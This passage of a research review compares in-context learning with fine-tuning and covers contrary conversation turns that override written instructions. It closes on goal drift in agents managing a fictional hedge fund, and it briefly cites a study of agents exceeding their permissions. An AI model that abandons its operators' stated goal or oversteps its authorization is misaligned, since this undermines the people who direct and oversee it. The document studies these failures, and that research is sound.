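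GPT-4o did well mainly on lists close to the original one. In one setting, it correctly transformed more than 90% of the lists within a distance of 1, while in another it correctly transformed only about 50% across the full range of lists. When the examples were more spread out, it also succeeded on more distant lists. This fits generalization by similarity, in which accuracy depends on which examples are closest.

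Similarity cannot be the whole explanation. Copying the output for 3, 3, 7 would give the wrong answer for 3, 4, 7, so the model must work out how changing the input affects the output. Even when all five examples were far from the new list, GPT-4o got all five numbers right 49% of the time. These results suggest that GPT-4o combined partial knowledge of the rule with adjustments to nearby examples.

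Accuracy was also lower when the examples were in one format and the new case in another than when both used the same format. It fell less for switches between lists and code than for switches between either of these and word problems. Li and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models do not use abstract rules, because a rule about numbers should apply in any format. But a model could also infer the rule correctly and then make a mistake in translating it into the new format.

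Training the weights does not reliably solve this problem. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) trained models to work out the shortest time needed for a plan whose steps could run in parallel. Models that learned the procedure from graphs or computer code often did badly on the same problems written in ordinary language. Training on graphs first and language second helped. A small Qwen model trained this way solved 78.2% of the language problems, compared with 69.8% after the same amount of training on language alone.

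Another limitation is that the models in *MIRAGE* gave single answers to separate puzzles. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) points out that such tests rely on fixed inputs and outputs, so the model never has to use the rule to plan a series of actions. An agent pursuing a goal would usually have to do that.

### The number game with a language model

Li and colleagues used rules that a model would rarely have seen, whereas Tenenbaum's number game uses familiar ideas, such as even numbers, squares and the numbers between 20 and 30. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave 255 sets of one to four numbers to OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model. For every set, the model judged whether each number from 1 to 100 fit the same concept. The researchers averaged the model's yes-or-no answers over ten rounds and compared the averages with existing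 data from people.

Given three examples, both the model and people usually settled on a mathematical rule. They also did so given 70 and 15, which are far apart but both multiples of five. Given 10 and 3, people accepted nearby numbers and became gradually less likely to accept numbers further away. The model showed much less of this gradual decline. Given a single example, such as 43, the model mostly accepted only that number, whereas people also accepted some nearby numbers and some that shared a mathematical property with it.

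Bazigaran and Sohn then fitted Tenenbaum's Bayesian model to the answers, adjusting how prior probability was split between mathematical rules and ranges of numbers. The best fit gave rules 90% of the prior probability for people and 100% for o1-mini. But the Bayesian model fit people's answers much better than o1-mini's. On a scale from 0 (identical patterns of answers) to 1, the mismatch was 0.30 for people and 0.49 for o1-mini.

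A simpler version dropped the prior probabilities and used only the hypothesis that made the examples most likely. It fitted o1-mini better, with a mismatch of 0.42, but fitted people worst of all, at 0.66. This version explains why o1-mini stayed so close to a single example. Under the size principle, a range containing only 43 gives the example 43 a probability of 1, and every larger concept gives it a lower probability. A learner with no prior preference for broader concepts will therefore accept only 43.

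The yes-or-no format may exaggerate the difference. If a learner gives 44 a 30% chance of belonging with 43 but always chooses the more likely answer, it will say "no" in all ten rounds and appear not to have generalized. The averages for people come from at least nine individuals, whose different answers can produce a gradual curve when averaged. The result also depends on the model, as GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 generalized less and showed less systematic patterns than o1-mini.

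*MIRAGE* found that nearby examples strongly influenced models, while models in the number game preferred rules. The two results are compatible if models use rules mainly when they already know them. "Multiples of five" is a familiar idea with a name, so a model can recognize it from two examples, but a model has to work out "Replace the first two numbers with the sum of the second and third" from the examples. The studies also used different models and asked for different kinds of answer, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

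### Pairs of numbers with made-up labels

*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) maps a model's response to every possible input in a task with no familiar answer. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, treated as a point on a square grid. A straight line divided the grid into two classes, "Baz" and "Rud". The researchers gave the main model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a prompt with up to 200 labelled pairs from each class and had it label a new pair. They repeated this for all 10,000 pairs.

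The model learned the task fairly well, but its mistakes followed two patterns. In one, it tended to extend a label to other pairs that shared a number with an example. If it had seen 30 and 10 labelled "Baz", it might also give that label to 30 and 80. The map of its answers therefore showed stripes along rows and columns. This is similarity based on exact matches, as in Medin and Schaffer's context model.

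The model also tended to draw the boundary close to the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal, as if classifying examples by which number was larger. Its boundary was too steep when the true angle was 30° and not steep enough when the true angle was 60°, so both errors were towards 45°. Comparing two numbers is a simple rule that will have appeared often in the model's training data, so the bias resembles the preference for familiar rules in the number game. Both biases were strongest with few examples but still visible with 200 per class.

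The order of the examples could override everything else. When "Baz" and "Rud" strictly alternated and each prompt ended with "Rud", the model answered "Baz" for every new pair, and even for pairs that its prompt had already labelled "Rud". This happened in all ten sets of examples. Longer repeating patterns, such as one that repeated every eight labels, had little or no effect.

The alternation is a rule that fits every example, like the sequence of answers in Wen and colleagues' test. Someone could easily create it by accident when alternating the labels to keep the examples balanced. In the office, if the sorted messages in the prompt alternated between "first" and "later", an assistant might sort the next message by its place in the sequence rather than its content.

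The researchers found the row, column and diagonal patterns in other models, including Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion. They also found weaker versions when they replaced the numbers with adjectives ranging from "abysmal" to "amazing". They did not test the largest models.

They also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, which changes a pretrained model's weights by training it further on new examples. A fine-tuned copy of Llama 3 reached similar accuracy from the same examples. It also did better when the boundary was horizontal, vertical or diagonal, but the boundary it learned leaned less towards the diagonal.

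The two ways of learning differed more clearly inside the model. Confavreux and colleagues recorded each layer's activity for every pair of numbers and measured how similar the patterns were. From the middle layers onwards, the fine-tuned model had two distinct patterns, one for each class, and much of the other information about the numbers had disappeared. When the same model learned from its prompt, the patterns remained varied in every layer. Two pairs that had both appeared as examples in the prompt, whatever their labels, also produced more similar activity than an example pair and a new pair from the same class.

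This difference fits the results from small transformers, which followed rules when using information in their weights and similarity when using information in context. A model that keeps only the information relevant to the label can barely compare cases on other features, while one that keeps everything can still be influenced by an irrelevant match. But Confavreux and colleagues did not alter the internal activity to see whether the answers would change, so they have not shown that this activity causes the difference in behaviour.

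### Learning from context and from fine-tuning

Discarding information may be harmless when every question has the same form, but a later question may need what the model discarded. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* tested this by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash new information in the prompt or fine-tuning it on the same information, then asking questions that required some inference. Most of the facts used nonsense words so that the model could not already know them.

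In one test, the model learned statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to infer that glon are less dangerous than femp. In another, it received descriptions of fictional celebrities, with the name first, and then had to choose the name that matched a description. With all the facts in its prompt, the model answered almost every question about the celebrities correctly. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, because it always chose names it had been trained to produce. In-context learning also worked better than fine-tuning on syllogisms, such as inferring from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon" that all troff are yomp.

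The advantage was smaller in a more complicated test with 110 categories of animals and objects. Here the fine-tuned model could sometimes reverse a fact, perhaps because other facts in the same body of knowledge pointed to the answer. When the only fact about a category was which larger category it belonged to, the model had difficulty with both methods.

The researchers also improved fine-tuning by having a model read the facts in a prompt and write down what followed from them, then adding these inferences to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set often did better than in-context learning. The original facts already implied the answers, so the improvement came from making them explicit. However, all the main experiments used one model, and the nonsense words may have made reasoning in context harder than it would be with real words.

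*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. In experiments from the 1920s onwards, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored mazes and ignored the food and water there, but went straight to the right place when they later needed one or the other. They had learned the locations before they had any use for them. The researchers argue that training a network's weights mostly fails to produce this kind of learning, because it stores what helps with the current task in a form suited to that task. A model trained to answer "Who did Plato teach?" may not be able to answer "Who taught Aristotle?", but it can answer either question if the prompt states that Plato taught Aristotle.

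### Why small transformers showed the opposite pattern

Chan and colleagues' small transformers followed a rule perfectly when they learned in their weights and relied on similarity when they learned in context. The Gemini experiments seem to reverse this, with in-context learning generalizing better than learning in the weights. The results disagree partly because the tests measured different things. In the partial exposure test, the model must label a new object, a task it was trained on, and ignore an irrelevant feature. To answer a question that reverses a fact, the model must use what it learned in a way it was never trained to.

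The explanation in *Latent learning* accounts for both results. It predicts that a model will learn a consistent link between inputs and outputs in its weights and apply it to new inputs, as the small transformers did, but will have trouble when the task itself changes. A model that generalizes more flexibly from context is therefore not necessarily using more rules. It could answer a reversed question by finding the relevant sentence in its prompt and rewording it.

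One of the Gemini experiments is harder to reconcile with the earlier results. The model had to learn an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, and the researchers withheld certain combinations of its rules, much as in a partial exposure test. In-context learning still did better than fine-tuning, especially with few examples. Pretraining is one likely reason. Chan and colleagues found some rule use in context when they tested a large pretrained model, and Gemini had also learned from a huge amount of text in which rules combine in new ways. Another difference is that the small transformers learned the task in their weights from the beginning, whereas fine-tuning made limited changes to a model that had already learned many other behaviors.

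In-context learning does not always generalize better than fine-tuning in pretrained models, either. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18 open models using artificial languages, in which a grammar determines which strings of symbols are allowed. It tested whether a model assigned higher probability to allowed strings than to similar strings that broke the grammar. Fine-tuning usually did better on new strings from the same language. The two did equally well on different languages, but only when the new language was close to the original. Ghosh and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement among earlier studies to unequal comparisons, such as stopping fine-tuning after very few rounds of training.

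They also found that in-context learning depended on which symbols made up the language, while fine-tuning did not. This agrees with the evidence from experiments with flipped labels and number pairs that tendencies from pretraining strongly affect what a model learns from its prompt.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes a difference in mechanism that may contribute to these results. Fine-tuning makes one fixed change to the model's weights that applies to every question. A transformer reading examples in its prompt can change how much each one counts for each new question. This lets it rely on the most similar examples, but also lets it find the sentence needed to answer a reversed question.

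Training can change how a model uses this flexibility. In *Contrast Matters* (2026), four open models were trained on prompts containing labelled examples, for tasks such as translation and writing database queries. When the training examples were always similar to the new case, the models later did worse on cases without a close match and copied labels from the prompt more often. When the training examples were random, the models later gained little from related examples in the prompt. Training on a mixture of similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems.

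Chan and colleagues' small transformers were also trained on prompts that always contained a close match. A developer could create the same reliance on similar cases in an office assistant by always including the most similar past messages in its training prompts. The assistant would then have little training on how to handle a message unlike any of those in its prompt.

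## A written instruction against contrary examples

The prompts in the previous section mostly conveyed a task through examples. When a prompt also states the goal in words, the examples can contradict it. Suppose the office assistant is told to handle urgent messages first, but the conversation so far shows it leaving ten urgent messages until later. When the eleventh arrives, it could follow the instruction or do what it did before. In Allen and Brooks's experiment, misleading resemblances caused errors even among people who knew the rule. With language models, researchers can also vary the number of contrary examples to see how many it takes to outweigh the instruction.

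### Up to fifty contrary turns

Camassa and Shiller began each conversation with a user message asking for a certain kind of reply to every question, such as the word "USA". They then inserted 1 to 50 turns in which the assistant replied differently, for example with "EU", and asked a final question that the model answered itself. They tried 12 different numbers of turns, with 35 sets of questions for each.

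The main experiment tested 13 models on 13 instructions. Five instructions called for the same word or sentence every time, and the other eight called for varied replies. For example, the user might ask for each question to be translated into Russian when the inserted turns contained French translations, or ask for JavaScript code when the inserted turns contained Python. The table shows how often each model followed the instruction, averaged over all numbers of turns, and the smallest number of turns at which it did so at most half the time.

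| Model | Fixed output: followed | Turns to reach half | Varied replies: followed | Turns to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
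| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

A single contrary turn reduced fixed outputs to half or less for four models. Llama 3.3 still followed the instruction 95% of the time after 50 turns. Camassa and Shiller could not explain why the two Llama models did so well.

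Larger models were not reliably better at following the instruction. With fixed outputs, the larger Gemma and Qwen3 models followed it less often than the smaller ones, and scores on two standard benchmarks did not predict the results. With varied replies, scores on an instruction-following benchmark correlated with the results at 0.55, just short of statistical significance.

Model size makes a clearer difference when an instruction conflicts with a habit from training than when it conflicts with examples in the prompt. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* told Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On reading questions that it could normally answer, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still gave the right answer 96% of the time. The model with 27 billion parameters did so 4% of the time. A model that can set aside a trained habit apparently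 won't always set aside a pattern in its prompt.

Training can help models follow instructions for both fixed outputs and varied replies. Camassa and Shiller compared versions of OLMo saved after different stages of training. The version trained only to imitate good responses followed 4% of the instructions in each case. Further training to favour the better of two responses raised this to 11% for fixed outputs and 22% for varied replies. A final stage of reinforcement learning did not raise either rate further.

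### Instructions that agree with training

Some of the fixed outputs expressed a value or a fact. When the instruction was to say "I love being helpful" and the inserted turns contained "I hate being helpful", the models followed the instruction 32% of the time. With the two sentences swapped, they followed it 18% of the time. They also followed an instruction to say that the earth is round more often than one to say that it is flat (33% versus 23%).

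Most of this difference came from a few models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instructions that agreed with its training 87% of the time and the opposite ones 6% of the time, so its average of 49% in the table is far from its rate for either kind.

Swapping the sentences also changes the contrary examples. When the instruction is to say "I hate being helpful", the inserted turns show the assistant saying something its training encourages. The experiment therefore can't show whether training strengthened the instruction in one version or the examples in the other.

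The effect was also less consistent with varied replies, where the model had to express a liking or dislike of helpfulness in a longer answer. The average gap was only 4 percentage points, and Kimi K2 followed the instruction to express dislike 51 points more often than the instruction to express liking.

### Variety of replies

Eleven of the 13 models followed instructions more often when the task called for varied replies than when it called for a fixed output. The tasks with varied replies also required the model to use the content of the question. To separate these two factors, Camassa and Shiller tested three more instructions on three models.

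One instruction was to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", but the answer in the inserted turns was always "economics". The model had to read the question but gave only a one-word answer. The other two instructions were to write a few sentences, one about animals and the other about geography, whatever the question was. In each case, the inserted replies were about the other topic. Replies in these two tasks varied but had nothing to do with the question.

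| Instruction | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "USA" | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question in one word | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Write about animals or geography (two versions) | 40% and 42% | 79% and 94% | 51% and 73% |
| Average of the eight varied tasks | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Varied replies helped Gemma and GPT-5.2 a lot, while having to use the question made little difference. Camassa and Shiller conclude that variety is the main source of robustness, perhaps because identical short replies make the pattern more prominent. They also suggest that copying depends on different mechanisms than following a described task does. A later section examines this suggestion.

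Llama 3.3 does not fit this conclusion, since it followed the instruction less often when the replies varied. The varied replies were also longer than the one-word answers, so length could explain part of the improvement in the other two models. A test with long but identical replies would help separate the effect of length from that of variety.

Models can still imitate their earlier replies when those replies vary. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier text. At each point in a new reply, the models they studied gave extra weight to text at about the same position in their earlier replies, even when the replies differed. This is consistent with imitation but doesn't prove that the attention pattern caused the models to repeat themselves.

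### Reasoning and self-prediction

Models followed the instructions much more often when they could reason before answering. Hermes 4's rate rose from 2% to 68% on fixed outputs and from 4% to 60% on varied replies. GPT-5.2's rate on varied replies rose from 57% to 92%.

The GPT-5.2 figures for fixed outputs are less certain. Camassa and Shiller's main table gives 10% without reasoning, but their table on reasoning gives 17%. That second table gives 64% with reasoning, while another gives 53%. The May 2026 version of the paper, apparently the only one, does not explain the differences. Whichever figures are right, reasoning improved the result by at least 36 percentage points.

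Smith and Sloman found that people, too, relied more on a rule when they reasoned aloud. Reasoning may help a model simply because the model restates the instruction just before answering, when the original may be dozens of turns back in the conversation.

Reasoning can have a stronger effect in other tasks. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes earlier tests in which Qwen3 models looked up numbers and kept a running total. Errors in the conversation led models of every size to make further errors, unless they reasoned first. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that telling a model to check its work was less effective.

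Just before the final question, Camassa and Shiller also asked the models to predict whether they would follow the instruction or the inserted turns. For fixed outputs, the predictions were right 83.5% of the time. But the models followed the instruction in only 26.8% of these trials, so always predicting that they would not follow it would have been right 73.2% of the time. Most of the models with the most accurate predictions nearly always copied the inserted turns and predicted that they would. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time but followed it 93% of the time.

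Asking for a prediction also changed how often some models followed the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 41% of the time without a prediction and 14% after making one, while GPT-5.2 rose from 10% to 33%. A developer who asks a model whether it will keep to its goal may therefore change whether it does.

### Why switching need not mean similarity

Like the instruction, the inserted turns can supply a rule, in this case the very simple "always answer EU". A model that infers this rule from the turns would answer "EU", and so would a model that copies the most similar turn. The experiment therefore measures how instructions compete with examples, but it can't distinguish between these two ways of using the examples.

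A model might also have good reason to abandon the instruction. The user kept asking questions without objecting to the wrong answers, so they may have changed their mind or misstated the request. Hermes 4 reasoned this way in one conversation where the user had asked for Russian but 43 inserted turns gave French. It identified the conflict, concluded that the user had probably meant French, and translated the question into French.

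Other examples of the model's reasoning are harder to defend. After eight turns of "I love being helpful", it concluded that its programming must prevent it from saying the opposite. In another conversation, it correctly concluded that the user wanted every answer from then on to be "USA", then answered "EU". A reasonable guess about the user's wishes can't explain that last error.

Camassa and Shiller tested this explanation by telling six models in advance that the assistant's early answers would be inserted, that the insertions would stop at some point, and that the models should take care to follow the instruction. If the models had been treating the inserted turns as evidence of what the user wanted, this warning should have left them little reason to do so.

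| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 14% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% |

The warning helped five of the six models, but four of those five still followed the inserted turns in about half of the trials or more. A mistaken belief about where the turns came from therefore explains only part of their behaviour. The improvement is hard to interpret because the warning both explains the inserted turns and repeats the instruction. GPT-5.2's result without the warning was 73%, far above its 10% in the main experiment, which suggests that this test used the reasoning version.

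Camassa and Shiller attribute Llama's fall from 100% to 52% to noise in a smaller sample. With 15 trials at each of several numbers of turns, chance is very unlikely to produce such a large fall. The warning also includes the answer that appears in the inserted turns, which may have made Llama more likely to give it.

Other experiments suggest that models rely on earlier replies more than a careful reader would. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) measured how closely a model's final answer resembled its previous one. The resemblance was about as strong when the earlier conversation was poor as when it was good, although a model weighing evidence should rely less on a poor answer. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), accuracy fell by 10 to 42% after one earlier mistake by the assistant and by 24 to 62% after five. On difficult science questions, more than 75% of the wrong choices by seven open models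 repeated a mistake already in the conversation.

The examples need to agree with one another. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) studied how behaviours such as refusing a request carry over from one turn to the next, and found that the carryover disappeared in inconsistent conversations. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed largely the same patterns as open models. The inconsistency result is compatible with both copying and inference, since a mixed history gives a model less to copy and less evidence about what to do.

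Inserted turns may also affect a model differently from its own mistakes. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models read replies to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by the others. Every model predicted the next word more confidently when reading its own text. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. When asked, models could also report that someone else had written the start of their reply. Large models may therefore distinguish inserted turns from their own to some degree, even without a warning. An agent on a long task writes its own history, which could influence it more strongly than inserted turns would.

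### Steady evidence and a sudden switch

A model can follow an instruction through many turns that contradict it and then abandon it within a few more. A simple Bayesian account can explain this switch even if every contrary turn counts equally as evidence that the instruction no longer applies.

The account uses log-odds. If p is the probability that the model follows the instruction, then its odds of doing so are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are

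L = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Log-odds of 0 mean that the instruction and the contrary pattern are equally likely to win. If every contrary turn subtracts a fixed amount k, the log-odds after N turns are

L(N) = L₀ − k · N

where L₀ is the value before any contrary turns. Subtracting a fixed amount from the log-odds divides the odds by a fixed factor. Suppose the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the instruction and each contrary turn halves them, which corresponds to k ≈ 0.69.

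| Contrary turns | Odds of following the instruction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 8 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 12 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 15 | 1 to 32 | 3% |

The first five turns lower the probability by 3 percentage points and the next five lower it by 47, although each turn carries the same weight. A developer who tested this model with five contrary turns would think it was robust.

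When the switch happens depends on the starting odds and the weight of each turn. If training made the instruction 32 times more plausible, the switch would come after 15 turns instead of 10. It would come after 5 if training made the instruction 32 times less plausible. Different starting odds could explain why Claude Opus 4.6 followed some instructions much longer than others. If a warning or more varied replies halved the weight of each turn, the switch would come after 20 turns.

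Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a more realistic version. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of someone with a particular trait, such as psychopathy or moral nihilism. They then measured the probability that it would answer the next question in the same way. Later examples add less than earlier ones, so their formula for the log-odds of matching the examples is

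L(N) = b + γ · N^(1 − α)

Here b is the starting value, which is negative when the model's usual behaviour opposes the examples. The number γ is the strength of the evidence, and α determines how quickly additional examples lose force. At α = 0, every example adds the same amount. The two behaviours become equally likely at

N* = ( −b / γ )^( 1 / (1 − α) )

With the starting odds and first-turn weight from the table, α = 0.5 would delay the switch from 10 turns to 100.

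The formula predicted the model's behaviour well, with a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and actual probabilities in settings that Bigelow and colleagues left out when fitting it. Berczi, Kim and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to Llama 3.3 70B, which took on the identity of a historical figure after about six biographical facts, or later if the prompt also contained contrary evidence.

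Both studies set the examples against the model's usual behaviour, not against a written instruction. The extension to Camassa and Shiller's experiment is plausible but untested. The formula also fits averages over many questions, so it may not describe how the model answers any one of them.

A simple similarity account predicts a more gradual change. In the context model, each contrary turn adds to a sum of similarities. If the instruction had the same weight as ten turns, the probability of following it after N contrary turns would be 10 / (10 + N), which is 50% after 10 turns and 17% after 50. But a learner that always chose the larger sum would switch all at once. Camassa and Shiller always took the model's most probable next word in their main experiment, so the shape of their curves can't be used to distinguish similarity from accumulating evidence.

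Varying the questions would be more informative. All the inserted turns could answer history questions with "EU", and the final question could be about either history or chemistry. A model that had inferred "always answer EU" would answer "EU" to both, while one that relied on similarity should return to "USA" more often for chemistry. Camassa and Shiller drew their factual questions at random from one collection, so their results can't distinguish between the two.

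### One sentence that changes an instruction

Contrary evidence does not always need many turns. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, by Goworek and Dubossarsky, tested the effect of a single sentence on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words. For example, the model might be told to interpret "mouse" as "letter" and then have to complete a sentence such as "She put a stamp on the envelope and mailed the".

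By itself, the redefinition raised the average probability of the substitute word ("mouse" in this example) from 0% to 59% across all the pairs, and lowered that of the usual word from 18% to 2%. Goworek and Dubossarsky then added a sentence between the instruction and the sentence to complete, without saying it was related to the instruction.

| Added sentence | After "read 'letter' as 'mouse'" | After "read 'mouse' as 'letter'" |
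|---|---|---|
| The letter eats crumbs | Almost no change | Preference reversed |
| The mouse eats crumbs | Preference reversed | Preference weakened |

"The letter eats crumbs" uses "letter" to mean a mouse, which agrees with the first instruction and contradicts the second. "The mouse eats crumbs" uses "mouse" normally. It undermines the first instruction by showing that the animal is still called a mouse. It affects the second less, perhaps because it suggests that "mouse" has kept its usual meaning as well as gaining a new one.

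Simple copying can't explain all of this. After the instruction to read "mouse" as "letter", a sentence containing "mouse" made the model less likely to produce "mouse". The model apparently responded to how the sentence used the word.

The added sentences had very little effect when there was no redefinition, so Goworek and Dubossarsky argue that the model combines the two sources of evidence. This result can still fit an account in which each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, because a large change in log-odds can barely change a probability that is close to zero. Increasing a probability from 0.01% to 1% multiplies the odds by about 100 but adds less than one percentage point.

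The study tested only one fairly old model and recorded only its next word. The instruction concerned how to interpret a word, but the test measured which word the model produced. A model could interpret the redefined word correctly and still not use it that way itself if the instruction left unclear whether it should.

### Following a description without examples

These experiments could suggest that written instructions influence models only weakly, or even that an instruction works mainly by putting certain words into the prompt. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, using prompts that described invented languages in words and gave no examples.

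One experiment used letter pairs that are rare in English. Each model wrote 50 stories for each of three prompts. The first prompt was for an ordinary English story of about 20 sentences. The second was also for an ordinary story but included a list of the rare pairs. The third presented the same list as the building blocks of a new language, in which the model had to write its story. The table shows the median share of the stories' letter pairs that were on the list.

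| Prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen, with reasoning | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary story, with the list shown | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Story in the invented language | 57% | 63% | 71% |

Merely seeing the list of letter pairs had a small but measurable effect in every model, but the difference between the last two rows shows that the models used the list mainly when the prompt told them to. The exception was Llama, which was tested without the training that teaches models to follow instructions. Its stories in the invented language contained hardly any more of the rare pairs than its ordinary stories with the list.

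In another experiment, the models had to add a second verb to each sentence and mark it with the ending "qw". When the prompt stressed that the second verb should be unrelated to the first, the verbs in each pair were less similar in meaning. In a third experiment, the models had to translate into a language that shared no characters with the prompt, and some produced exactly the right answer. These results are hard to explain by copying or by similarity to visible examples, because the prompts contained no correct outputs.

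Even so, producing text that fits a description does not show that a model represents the rule in Hahn and Chater's sense, or that it would keep following the description if the conversation began to contradict it. Zimmerman and colleagues inserted no contrary replies, but they noticed that some outputs followed the instructions for a while and then fell into repetitive loops. The text a model has already written in an answer also becomes part of the context for what it writes next.

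## Agents that must keep a stated goal over a long task

An agent acts through tools, such as functions for sending email or buying shares, and sees each result before it acts again. The record of its actions stays in its context, so after a few hundred actions the stated goal may be one paragraph among tens of thousands of words about what the agent has done. Turns that contradict an instruction can outweigh it when they are inserted into a short conversation, and on a long task the agent's own actions can become contrary examples.

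Researchers use "goal drift" in several ways. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to a temporary subgoal that displaces the overall task, as when an agent keeps searching a topic after finding what it needs. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study agents that exceed their permissions, which happens mostly early in a run. The experiments below concern gradual departure from a goal in the system prompt.

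Drift also differs from the mistakes that accumulate over a long task, because a drifting agent moves towards another goal, while those mistakes need not favour any particular outcome. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success falls roughly geometrically with the number of steps. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete 100 steps without an error 37% of the time.

### A fund manager with one goal

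In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a portfolio at a fictional hedge fund. The system prompt gave each agent one goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every quarter, the agent received a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and it could look up the companies' emissions and buy or sell their stocks. No stock served both goals well. For example, in one quarter analysts expected an oil producer to grow by 11% and a solar company by 1.67%.

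In one version of the experiment, the agent also received messages that favoured the other goal. A pension fund might complain that the environmental policy was costing retirees money, or a news article might praise a competitor for dropping such a policy. The messages never told the agent to change its goal. If it started buying the wrong stocks anyway, it received articles approving of the new strategy.

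In another version, the system prompt told the agent to maximize profits until the fund managed $5 billion, then minimize emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. Arike and colleagues call the first part the instrumental phase, because its temporary goal was a means to the final one. The experimenters fixed the length of this phase in advance, at between 2 and 64 quarters, but the agent had to check the fund's size and notice when to switch. By then, more than 95% of its portfolio was in stocks that suited the temporary goal. The agent now had to stop doing what it had correctly done in every earlier quarter.

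### Two drift scores

The first score measures drift through action. It compares how the agent spends its budget with how the same model spends it in a baseline run without pressure or a temporary goal:

drift through action = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent spends on stocks suited to the final goal in the baseline run, and φ_e is the same share in the test run. If the agent spends 80% of its budget on suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Leaving money unspent in the test run also raises the score. A negative result counts as zero.

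The second score measures drift through inaction, or failing to sell old holdings after the switch. It is the share of the final portfolio in unsuitable stocks minus the same share in the baseline. If high-emission stocks made up half of an agent's final portfolio and a tenth of the baseline's, the agent would score 0.4, even if all its new purchases were right.

The tested models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all date from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. When the goal was stated briefly and the agent faced 30 quarters of pressure, scores for drift through action ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for minimizing emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for maximizing profits. The two more capable models drifted furthest under the profit goal. Reminding the agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift in every case.

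Goal switching was harder, even with an emphatic prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after an instrumental phase of 16 quarters, without outside pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs, some with an instrumental phase of 64 quarters. Drift through inaction was generally larger. For example, without outside pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks after the switch but sold too few of the old ones.

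### Distance from the instruction or exposure to other behaviour

A longer instrumental phase puts more text between the instruction and the current decision, adds examples of pursuing the temporary goal, and makes the portfolio more complicated. Arike and colleagues tested these three explanations separately by changing what the agent saw before the switch.

| Change to the instrumental phase | Explanation tested | Result |
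|---|---|---|
| A single message of the same length that repeats one token | Distance from the instruction | Much less drift than in the original, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction score |
| The real user messages, with random strings in place of the agent's replies and tool results | Exposure to earlier behaviour | More drift as the number of random replies grew |
| An empty context with the system prompt and portfolio intact | A more complicated portfolio | No clear rise in drift with a longer phase |

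The first result is evidence against distance as the main cause. But a model can easily ignore a block of one repeated token, so meaningful text of the same length might weaken an instruction more.

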